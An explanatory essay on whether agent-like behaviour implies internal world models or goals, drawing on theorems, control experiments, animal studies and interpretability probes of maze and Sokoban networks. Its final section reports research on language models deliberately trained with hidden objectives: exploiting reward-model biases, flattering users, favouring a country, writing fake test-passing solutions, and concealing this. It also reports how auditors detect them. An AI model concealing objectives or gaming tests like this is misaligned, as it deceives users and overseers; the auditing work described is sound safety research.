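Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, derive a world model from an agent's competence at many tasks. Their agent receives a goal as input and chooses actions based on that goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and its transition probabilities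 never change. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof is a procedure for extracting the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7. We give it a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- start with action A, then push the door ten times and have it open at most r times
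- start with action B, then push the door ten times and have it open more than r times

The robot's first action shows which result it is betting on. With r = 6, the door will open more than six times with probability 65%, so B is the best choice. With r = 7, it will open at most seven times with probability 62%, so A is best. If the robot chooses B at r = 6 and A at r = 7, its choices imply a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 that a single push opens the door. Longer sequences of pushes narrow this range.

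If P is the true probability of a transition, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with goals of up to 101 steps and a robot at least half as successful as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.09. The bound is useless for one-step goals (n = 1). The paper also proves that nothing can be learned about the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error still shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

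*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. An agent with δ equal to one half could choose its first action by tossing a coin, so its choice would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that do not randomise, and that the theorem holds even if the agent cannot see which state it is in.

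The proof of the last extension makes the theorem look less like a result about planning. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually push the door as often as necessary. After making the right bet, it can move blindly and still be optimal, and it may even achieve the goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

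Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The procedure uses only the agent's behaviour, so it would work equally well on a lookup table with a row for every goal and history. Together, the table's entries would determine the probability that the door opens, although no single part of the table would represent it. Researchers have found some evidence of planning in trained networks, but it comes from examining the networks' internals.

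### Why a model is easier to prove than a goal

Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues compare these with their own result, which derives a model from a policy and a goal, so the goal has to be known from the start. The other theorems also take the goal as given, whether it is low entropy, a utility, a set of good states or a target for the plant.

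Wentworth's argument about memory suggests why it is hard to do the same for goals. A system only has to remember what varies between occasions. The traveller must therefore remember the forecast, but not the wish to stay dry and unburdened, which never changes. That wish can be built into the rule for taking umbrellas.

The argument does apply to goals that vary. Suppose a robot receives its destination in the morning and finds out in the afternoon which roads are open. If every pair of destinations calls for different routes on at least some afternoons, the robot's memory must distinguish all the destinations. Something inside the robot then represents the destination and affects what it does, as the setting of a thermostat's dial does. The robot still need not evaluate plans, since it might only use the stored destination to look up a route in a table. If a system's goal has been the same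 throughout its training or design, the argument does not require the system to represent that goal at all.

### Limited size and many environments

The current version of Garrabrant's question is more modest. *Agent structure problem* describes it as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour *probably* has agent-like structure. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, asks whether filtering a large class of systems for agent-like behaviour would leave systems with agent-like structure. The project behind that post was too short to find and prove a theorem.

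Successful behaviour plausibly requires an internal model or goal if we assume that the system is small and must succeed in many environments. The earlier robot, for example, has a different target on each grid. With six grids or fewer, a plain list of its moves is shorter than a path-finding program with a list of targets, but with seven or more the list of moves is longer. With a thousand grids, a robot with 10,000 bits of memory could hold the path-finding program and its targets but not the list of moves. Even without that memory limit, if we wrote programs by tossing coins, we would get the path-finding program with its targets more than 2⁷⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as often as the list of moves.

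This rules out the list but not every alternative to planning. If the grids have no walls, the robot can move sideways until it is in the target's column and then move up or down. This short rule finds a shortest path on any open grid without searching or predicting anything. The rule does use the target's position, much as a thermostat with a dial uses its setting. The implication holds only if the environments differ in ways that no short rule can handle, and nobody has shown exactly when that is the case. Limits on computing time have the opposite effect to limits on size, because a system that has to answer quickly does better to store the results of planning than to plan.

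In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth expects some counterexamples to work only under very specific conditions, so they could be dismissed as unlikely to arise by themselves in a large system. A real disproof would have to show that nothing basically like the conjecture is true. The rule for open grids might be one of these fragile counterexamples, since a single wall can defeat it. Thermostats and wasps are harder to dismiss because engineers and evolution keep producing them, although their range of behaviour may be too narrow to count as agent-like. Garrabrant warned against defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, which would make the conjecture true by definition.

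According to the Dovetail wiki's page *Behavior versus structure*, the difference matters in practice because a system that behaves like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, whereas a system with the structure of an agent would. For example, a list of moves for seven grids is useless on an eighth, while a planner only needs to be told the new target.

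## Tests that change the circumstances

An experimenter can distinguish a planner from a list of moves by testing them on an unfamiliar grid, and the same idea works for other controllers. A fixed rule and a cost function fitted to it produce the same actions in the circumstances used for the fitting. If the experimenter changes what the actions achieve, the rule still produces the old actions, but minimising the cost function usually produces new ones.

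### A motor at half strength

Take a device that moves in steps, with x₊ = x + b·u, where b is the strength of its motor. The cost is x² + u², added up over all steps. If the lowest total cost from position x is Px², the best push minimises

x² + u² + P(x + bu)²

This gives u = −kx with k = bP/(1 + b²P). With the best push, the expression must equal Px² again, which determines P and leaves, for positive b,

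k = (√(b² + 4) − b)/2

At b = 1, the best gain is 0.618. An observer who measures this gain can't tell whether the device stores the number or calculates it from the cost. If the motor's strength is then halved to b = 0.5, a device that minimises x² + u² using the new strength moves to a gain of 0.781, while a device with a fixed rule stays at 0.618. A third device might double its gain to 1.236, which restores its original motion. That would suggest it maintains a certain speed of return, regardless of effort.

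The trivial cost (u + 0.618x)² predicts no change, because a gain of 0.618 keeps it at zero for every b. A device that stays at 0.618 is therefore still optimal for something. The experiment can only compare specific hypotheses, but it does this well. At b = 1, all the costs

(1 − s)x² + 2s·xu + u²

with s between 0 and 0.618 have the same best gain. At one end of the range is x² + u², and at the other is the trivial cost. Halving b separates them. The best gain is 0.781 for s = 0, about 0.725 for s = 0.3 and 0.618 for the trivial cost, so a single new measurement picks out one member of the family. An observer who wants to keep a cost of the form x² + r·u² for the unchanged device has to raise r from 1 to 1.81 when the motor weakens, much as the thermostat's observer had to cut the switching penalty in the draughtier house.

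Reversing the motor (b = −1) is a far more revealing test than weakening it. With the weaker motor, the old gain gives a cost-function value only about 3% higher than the best gain does, so an optimiser might reasonably leave it unchanged. With the reversed motor, the fixed rule pushes the device away from the mark, increasing its distance by 62% at every step, while an informed optimiser reverses its pushes.

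This test works only if the optimiser has the new value of b. One that still uses b = 1 will calculate a gain of 0.618 and behave just like the fixed rule. If it can compare its predictions with what happens, a single push may be enough to correct it, because it predicts a movement of u and moves by only u/2. An experimenter who measures the gain before the device can make this correction learns nothing about its objective.

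### Disturbing a variable

Often the experimenter has no candidate cost and first wants to know what a system keeps steady. William Powers proposed a test for this. He founded perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms act to keep their perceptions at preferred values. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes the test as disturbing what the system perceives in various ways and observing which actions result. If the system's actions cancel most of the disturbance to a variable, the experimenter has probably found a controlled variable. If the variable moves as far as physics would predict if nothing opposed the disturbance, the experimenter tries another.

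Powers liked to demonstrate this with two knotted rubber bands. A volunteer holds one end and tries to keep the knot over a dot while the demonstrator moves the other end. A 10 cm pull by the demonstrator would shift the knot 5 cm if the volunteer kept still, but the volunteer pulls 10 cm the other way and the knot hardly moves. Someone watching only the hands might think the volunteer was mirroring the demonstrator. Replacing the volunteer's band with one twice as stiff would settle the matter, because a volunteer who was keeping the knot over the dot would then pull only 5 cm, while one who was mirroring would still pull 10 cm.

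The experimenter also has to check that the correction depends on what the system perceives. A volunteer can't keep the knot in place while blindfolded, whereas a marble rolls back to the bottom of its bowl without perceiving anything.

Two variables that a person might be controlling can change together until a test separates them. In *Just Following Instructions*, Marken describes a demonstration with a target disk and some surrounding disks. While the surrounding disks stay constant, a participant seems to be controlling the size of the target. Varying them shows that the participant is controlling the relationship between the target and the other disks. Marken concludes that instructors should not assume people are controlling what they have been told to control.

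The oven behind the thermostat was an accidental version of the same test, because it made the temperature at the sensor (the controlled variable) differ from the temperature of the house. The test is good at finding a target like this, but it doesn't show that a controller stores a cost function, since a thermostat passes the test without one.

### Making the reward worthless

Giving a system the chance to learn about a change creates a new problem, because with enough practice, simple trial and error could also raise a stored gain from 0.618 to 0.781. Ideally the system would learn about the change without practising the action under the new conditions. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) found a way to do this with rats.

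Their rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food, while another kind arrived whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then made one of the two foods aversive while the rats were away from the lever. The usual method is to follow the food with an injection that causes nausea. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Rats that had learned to dislike the food from the lever pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food.

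De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that this result requires the rat to know that pressing produces that particular food, and to use the food's present value to decide whether to press. These requirements are close to the working criterion for an explicit objective.

Withholding the food matters because a rat that tasted the bad food after each press could gradually learn to press less, without anticipating anything. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) reports that rats with an aversion to the sugar pellets pressed as much as rats without one in a test without rewards, but pressed less when the presses produced pellets again. An experimenter who ran only the second test might have concluded that the rats were anticipating the outcome.

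In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less once the food lost its value, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing as before. The standard interpretation is that extended training turns a goal-directed action into a habit, which the lever and its surroundings trigger directly. The food's value shaped the habit but no longer affects it, so that value has gone from an explicit objective to an embedded one.

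Later experiments made this neat story less certain:

- Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) gave rats long training with two levers that produced different foods. These rats remained sensitive to the foods' value, but rats trained with one lever, and given the other food for free, did not.
- *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) found that rats pressing for alcohol pressed less if they had just had some, even after at least 100 training sessions.
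- In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats were insensitive to the food's value after two or eight sessions and became sensitive after sixteen, which is the opposite of what the habit story predicts.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in people through extra training, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a pedal to avoid a shock to the left or right wrist. One group had two practice trials for each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students, and checked whether they still pressed the pedal for that side. The group with more practice was no more likely to do so. Because the students had been told, ignorance of the change can't explain any needless presses. But de Wit and colleagues point out that a needless press could come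 from a strong habit or from weak control by goals, and that the test alone can't distinguish the two.

The amount of training is evidently a poor guide to whether an action is goal-directed. Experimenters have to devalue the outcome and look.

### Muscles that keep their old proportions

Several muscles can often produce the same force, so the nervous system has to divide the work between them. Models that minimise effort or variability predict many of the divisions people use. In *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* (2012), de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll tested whether the brain calculates these divisions. They changed the muscles because, they note, researchers who infer a cost from a set of movements can't use the same movements to test whether people are optimal.

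Suppose two equal muscles pull in the same direction and together must produce a force of 10. If the cost is the sum of the squared activities, it is lowest when each muscle contributes 5. Now suppose one muscle stops having any effect. An optimiser would raise the working muscle to 10 and reduce the other to 0. A controller that keeps the old proportions would raise both to 10, doubling the activity of the muscle that has no effect.

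In the experiments, people pushed with their wrist held in place to move a cursor to 16 targets arranged in a circle. Electrodes recorded the activity of five wrist muscles, and a computer could calculate the cursor's position from that activity instead of from the real force. The experimenters could therefore use software to remove a muscle's effect on the cursor or make it erratic. In another experiment, they weakened a real muscle by forcibly stretching it while stimulating it electrically.

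| Change to one muscle | What an optimiser would do with it | What people did with it |
|---|---|---|
| It no longer affects the cursor | Eventually stop using it | Used it 2.87 times as much |
| Its effect on the cursor becomes erratic | Use it less | Used it as much as before |
| Real damage weakens it | Use it 1.17 times as much | Used it 1.80 times as much |

People had not reduced their use of the virtually cut muscle after 768 trials, or about an hour and a half. After both the virtual cut and the real damage, scaling up the old pattern predicted people's muscle activity well. The optimal model's predictions for the damaged muscle had no significant relation to what people did.

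A fourth experiment tested whether people were unable to produce the new patterns because the nervous system activates certain muscles together. The wrist muscles pull in different directions depending on whether the palm faces up or down, and people naturally use a different pattern in each position. The experimenters had people hold the palm down while the computer moved the cursor as if the palm were facing up. The palm-up pattern would have worked well, and everyone could produce it with the palm up, but their muscle activity stayed closer to the palm-down pattern.

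Another objection is that two hours is too short for the brain to optimise again. De Rugy and colleagues reply that people learned to reach the targets within that time, so it would be strange if they could change their commands enough to succeed but not enough to succeed efficiently. This reply is only partly convincing, because scaling up an old pattern until the cursor reaches the target is much easier than finding the best new one. De Rugy and colleagues also concede that the brain may be slow to update its model of the muscles, and report that other experiments have found near-optimal responses to some changes and not to others. The results count strongly against a brain that recalculates the activity of each muscle as it goes along, but less strongly against one that optimises over weeks.

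The people in these experiments did pursue a goal, since they corrected their pushes until the cursor reached the target. The cursor's position would pass Powers's test. Like the device that doubled its gain to restore its old motion, they recovered the result without reconsidering the cost of producing it. A system can therefore be goal-directed in choosing where to push even if it chooses how to push by habit.

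### The wasp and the cricket

Digger wasps, which came up in the discussion of Garrabrant's conjecture as creatures of pure routine, owe this reputation to a famous test. A female *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects again. Once, she did this forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mechanical behaviour, and Dennett retold the story for decades.

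Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did see one wasp repeat the inspection forty times. But he also visited a second colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Later observers found just as much variation:

- George and Elizabeth Peckham's American wasp abandoned the inspection after four repetitions on two days and after seven on another.
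- Gerard Baerends, working with a different species that hunts caterpillars, counted up to twenty repetitions before a wasp broke off.
- Jane Brockmann (1985) tested 31 wasps, moving the prey up to fifteen times. Twelve inspected every time, ten broke the routine, five gave up looking for the prey and four did not finish for other reasons.

The popular version comes from a 1963 book on the brain by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. According to Keijzer, the likely source of Wooldridge's account mentions the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph.

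Even the wasps that never broke the routine may not have failed the test. Some wasps use the trip inside to turn round, so they can't pull the prey in without it. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck in the burrow. Suppose an inspection takes one unit of effort, and skipping it carries a 5% risk of losing a nest worth 100 units. Inspecting is then worthwhile, and still is the fortieth time if the burrow might have changed since the last inspection. An experimenter has to know what the inspection is for before calling the behaviour irrational.

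Baerends and his wife found a better way to learn this. They gave wasps plaster nests and changed the number of caterpillars inside. The wasps adjusted how much food they brought according to what they had found when they inspected the nest, and the effect lasted into the next day. A wasp can therefore adapt to changes in her larva's food supply even if she responds rigidly when someone moves her prey.

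### A causal definition of agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on this kind of experiment. An agent, roughly, is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is optimal for blocking the water, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices could misclassify such a rock, because the comparison considers only what a system actually does.

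They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, but the floor is icy, and the mouse ends up on its chosen side only 75% of the time. Choosing right gets it the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left 30%. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse normally slides the wrong way, choosing left becomes better. A mouse that learns of either change and switches sides is adapting to what its actions do.

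To test this systematically, the experimenter draws a graph of the relevant variables and gives each one a second node, called its mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's decision is its policy, and the mechanism of its position is the ice. The experimenter then changes one mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed, and draws an arrow from it to the policy if the policy changes.

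For a thermostat, we can use three variables. The switch affects the room's temperature, and the temperature affects the residents' comfort. The test then runs as follows:

1. Change the mechanism of the temperature by making the heater cool the room. An existing thermostat keeps its switching rule, so there is no arrow.
2. Change the mechanism of comfort by bringing in residents who prefer 26 °C. If nobody touches the thermostat, its rule again stays the same. With no arrows, the graph contains no agent.
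3. Now count the designers as part of the system, and tell them about each change before they build the thermostat. They would reverse the rule for the cooling unit and raise the thresholds for the new residents, so both arrows appear.
4. To separate ends from means, make comfort independent of the temperature, for instance by sending the residents away for good. The designers no longer have a reason to care whether the heater heats or cools, so the arrow from the temperature's mechanism disappears. Temperature was only a means.
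5. Reconnect comfort to the temperature and disconnect the switch from the heater. No switching rule can affect comfort any more, so the designers stop responding to the residents' preferences too. This confirms that they adapted the rule for the sake of its effect on comfort.

The graph now shows the switch as a decision and comfort as its goal. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which are fixed after training but would have turned out differently in a different training environment. This fits the distinction between explicit and embedded objectives. With the designers left out, the test checks whether the device itself pursues comfort. Including them changes the question to whether comfort shaped the device.

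The result also depends on which variables the graph includes. If we leave out comfort, the test labels temperature as the goal, because the graph no longer includes the downstream effect that explains why the designers care about temperature. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the choice of variables as a frame for modelling the system.

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and to which changes. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. The researchers therefore treat agency as a matter of degree, placing the thermostat below a fish and a fish below a human. A scale also describes the muscle experiments better than a yes or no does, since people adapted their force within minutes but had not adapted how they divided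 it among their muscles after two hours.

### Prepared rules and limited optimisers

A system can pass these tests without containing the cost it seems to minimise. Suppose an engineer adds one instruction to the thermostat, "if the room cools while the unit is on, reverse the switch". The thermostat now adapts when someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so it satisfies Kenton and colleagues' definition for that change, but it stores no cost and compares no outcomes. Likewise, the device with the weakened motor could estimate b from its last movement and use it in the formula k = (√(b² + 4) − b)/2. It would compute the best gain for every motor strength, although only the engineer used the cost x² + u², to derive the formula.

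Experimenters can make this explanation less plausible by choosing changes that nobody is likely to have prepared for. For example, if each push took effect one step late, the best push would also depend on the previous one, which the formula ignores. Experimenters can also combine changes, because a table with a prepared response to every combination would need 100,000 rows for just five kinds of change with ten settings each. But no finite number of tests can rule out a prepared rule completely, because any system that adapts also follows a fixed rule, one that determines its next action from everything it has sensed so far.

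A system with an objective can also fail a test, so failure is weaker evidence that an objective is absent than it may seem. The cart that searches through plans would keep its old damping after its mass doubled if its program did not allow the stored mass to change. Its objective would be as explicit as before, but its model would be wrong. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies agents, but the proof assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change, so it doesn't cover a system like this or people who would need a month to retrain their muscles.

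An experimenter can reduce the second problem by making the change larger, giving the system more time to adapt or providing a clearer signal. People can be told about the change, as de Wit's students were. With the cart, an engineer can bypass learning by typing in the new mass. Doing the same to a trained network requires finding and altering the internal activity that carries the relevant information.

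## Evidence from inside learned networks

A trained neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. These numbers have no labels, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

Researchers mainly use two tools. A probe is a small program trained to read some fact, such as the position of a target, from a network's activations. Probes are usually linear, which means they calculate a weighted sum w·g of the activations g for each possible answer, then pick the answer with the highest sum. An activation intervention changes some activations while the network is running, to see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers can combine the tools by adding an answer's weights w to the activations, which raises that answer's sum by |w|², and checking whether the network then acts as if the answer were true.

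Evidence about a goal comes in three grades:

1. A probe can decode information about the goal from the activations.
2. Changing that information redirects the network's behaviour as the goal would predict.
3. The network chooses actions by comparing their consequences.

The cart with the engineer's notebook copied into its spare memory reaches only the first grade. The cart with a knob backed by a table of gains reaches the second, and the cart that searches through plans reaches all three. We can distinguish the last two by inspecting them, even where they behave alike.

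### A maze with movable cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

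In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the two, a formula based on three distances predicted its choice 82% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps needed to reach it. Cheese that is close in a straight line therefore attracts the network even when walls make the route long.

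About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues picked out eleven channels that were active where the cheese was, and replaced their activations with those from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels evidently affect movement mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

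Setting one of the 32,768 activations at this stage to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. This is evidence of redirection, though only partial. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all eleven channels, so the network must also track the cheese in some other way. The experiments also don't show that the network compares routes, because a system can be redirected without comparing options, as a thermostat is when someone turns its dial.

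### Planning without a planner

Evidence of comparison comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have trained networks to play it well by model-free reinforcement learning, which gives the network neither a planner nor a model of the game. These networks solve more levels when given extra time to compute before moving, which suggests that they plan.

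Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside one such network. They guessed that the network would represent two facts about each square, namely the direction in which the player will next push a box off it and the direction from which the player will next step onto it. Either answer could also be "never". Linear probes decoded both facts from that square's activations. Each probe had only 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible answers, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. The probes also did much better than similar probes that were given the board instead of the activations.

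To test whether the network used this information, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short route, which the network normally takes, or a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. The network then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. With random weights of similar size, it did so about 30% of the time. Redirecting a box instead of the player worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random weights.

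These interventions changed the route, but the boxes still ended up on the targets. The interventions show that the network follows an internal plan, but not where it stores its goal, if it stores one.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was less direct. In some levels, the probes first decoded a tempting but impossible route and then a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps, the decoded plan came to match its later moves more closely. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about when its plans became easy to decode. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a network of this kind paces in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it extra time. Its internal plan predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead.

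### How the network chooses a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning method from the network's weights. Of its 96 channels, 59 store paths. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box or the player on that square will move right. The network builds a plan as follows:

1. It marks the beginnings of possible paths next to the boxes and the targets.
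2. Small grids of weights, which the network applies at every square, extend the paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These weights encode where each move leads.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Several interventions support this account. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the network's success rate by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 11%. Removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left two competing paths active instead of one. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 allowed the network to solve a 40-by-40-square level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels.

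The network seems to really compare actions by their consequences, though crudely. It drops a path because a box pushed along it would hit a wall, and keeps a path that connects a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser.

However, the objective is only partly explicit. During training, the network lost 0.1 points for each step, but the strength of a path in the channels does not depend on its length. The network usually chooses the shorter path because all paths grow at the same speed, so the shorter one connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose the longer of two paths. The preference for short routes is therefore an embedded objective.

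The targets' positions, by contrast, have their own channels. These positions change from level to level, so the network has to represent them. The part of the goal that never changes, that boxes belong on targets, seems to exist only in the weights that start paths at the targets. Wentworth's argument about memory would lead us to expect this division.

### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues, who found that GPT-OSS-20B picks up useless keys, also probed its activations as it moved around their grids, just before and just after it reasoned in writing about its next move.

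Before the reasoning, a small neural network used as a probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. It did best on 11 by 11 grids, with 76% accuracy compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded map was blurred, but the probe's best estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average.

Accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. Accuracy for the next move rose from 42% to 66%, where guessing would give 25%. This rise is not very surprising, since the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning. Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning than after it. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from its surroundings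 to its immediate action.

Arghal and colleagues also checked whether the model's moves suited the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on that map, as were 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. They infer that many of the mistakes came from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This inference is uncertain because the real grid explained the moves slightly better than the decoded one, with 87% of moves optimal on the real grid. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was right on the real grid 61% to 87% of the time, depending on grid size. Some of the errors in the decoded map may therefore come from the probe and not from the model.

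The interventions give more reason for caution. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing one layer at a time did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing all the layers together always worked, but replacing every activation for the grid is much like showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the model keeps the information it uses.

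This study therefore provides evidence that the information can be decoded from the model, but not that changing it redirects the model's behaviour. The model may spread the information over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest, or it may not use the information that the probe decodes.

The objection that decodable information need not be used also applies to the Sokoban probes. Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the network's activations to try to make it choose a different move. Using the probe for the player's movement to make these changes worked 21% of the time, while changing the corresponding path channels directly worked 53% of the time. Both rates are low partly because these channels don't matter while the player is pushing a box. The probe had also given weight to channels that merely varied along with the plan. Interventions have largely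 answered the objection for the maze and Sokoban networks.

### Who decides what counts as a goal

All these studies looked for a particular goal or plan, but *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) is an attempt to detect goal-directedness in general. Xu and Rivera began with small artificial worlds of ten states and four actions. Half of their policies were optimal for randomly generated rewards, and the other half chose actions arbitrarily. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability p that a policy came from the optimised half, and defined its goal-directedness as p/(1 − p), so a policy with p = 0.8 scores 4. The most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state, which optimised policies did less often.

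For language models, Xu and Rivera needed a substitute for the two groups of policies, so they trained copies of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on mathematics problems. For some copies, the training corrected every token (a word or part of a word), and for others only one random token per problem. They treated the second kind as more goal-directed, because an agent that rarely receives rewards has to look further ahead to obtain them. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds by their activations. It also correctly ranked models trained on a different set of problems, where the training corrected one token, ten tokens or all of them.

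The classifier detects something about how a model was trained, but only the experimenters' labels connect this to goals, and the connection looks weak. A model corrected on one random token still only has to predict that token, so this training adds no pressure to look ahead. Since nobody knows whether either kind of model had a goal, the experiment doesn't show that a goal can be decoded.

Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally to the assumption that goals correspond to distinct states inside a system. To test this assumption, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

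That conclusion seems too strong. If the tasks differ enough, anyone could tell which one a network had learned by trying it on a few examples of each. The weights determine the network's answers, so they must contain this information, and the experiment shows that a classifier can fail to find it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. This is a problem for any universal detector of goals, such as the one Xu and Rivera hoped to build, but less so for researchers who train new probes for each network and test them by intervention. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same planning mechanisms in four more networks with the same design, and Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a network with a different design.

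They also object that a goal may not be fully represented inside the system. A mouse could search for cheese while its brain represents the cheese only as something yellow. Someone who found the relevant brain state would still have to offer the mouse a lemon, or white cheese, to learn what it was after. Inspecting a system's internals therefore can't replace experiments that change its surroundings.

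Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study of mice whose brain cells track progress through a task and do not represent a specific goal. Similarly, the Sokoban network plans without storing a single cost that an experimenter could edit, which is a good reason not to expect every planner to contain one. Inspecting the network was still useful, because it showed researchers which parts of the objective were explicit and which were embedded.

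### Objectives that researchers planted

Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty about labels by training an objective into a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the behaviour, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

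Sheshadri and colleagues then tested such tools on a larger scale. They produced 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or flattering the user, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 had ten guesses to identify each model's behaviour.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The most successful tool, at 58%, used a second model to write many different openings for the target model to continue, and did not look inside the target model. Inspection tools raised success from 40% to 47% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, these tools made the investigator slightly less successful.

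In one case, sparse autoencoders raised the success rate from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. They revealed features related to AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about regulation and discover the model's bias against it. But a tool that only varied the prompts succeeded in 15 of 16. Part of the problem was the investigator, which saw features related to programming contests in another model but failed to discover that the model was writing fake solutions that only passed the tests. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same evidence.

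Having the original model for comparison also helps. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that a model gave to possible next tokens before and after additional training. Some tokens scored higher afterwards even in unrelated text, such as "cake" in a model trained on false facts about baking. In a model with planted biases like those in the original audit, the method found tokens related to about a third of the biases without any targeted questions. It needs only output scores, so even this success doesn't depend on reading internal activations.

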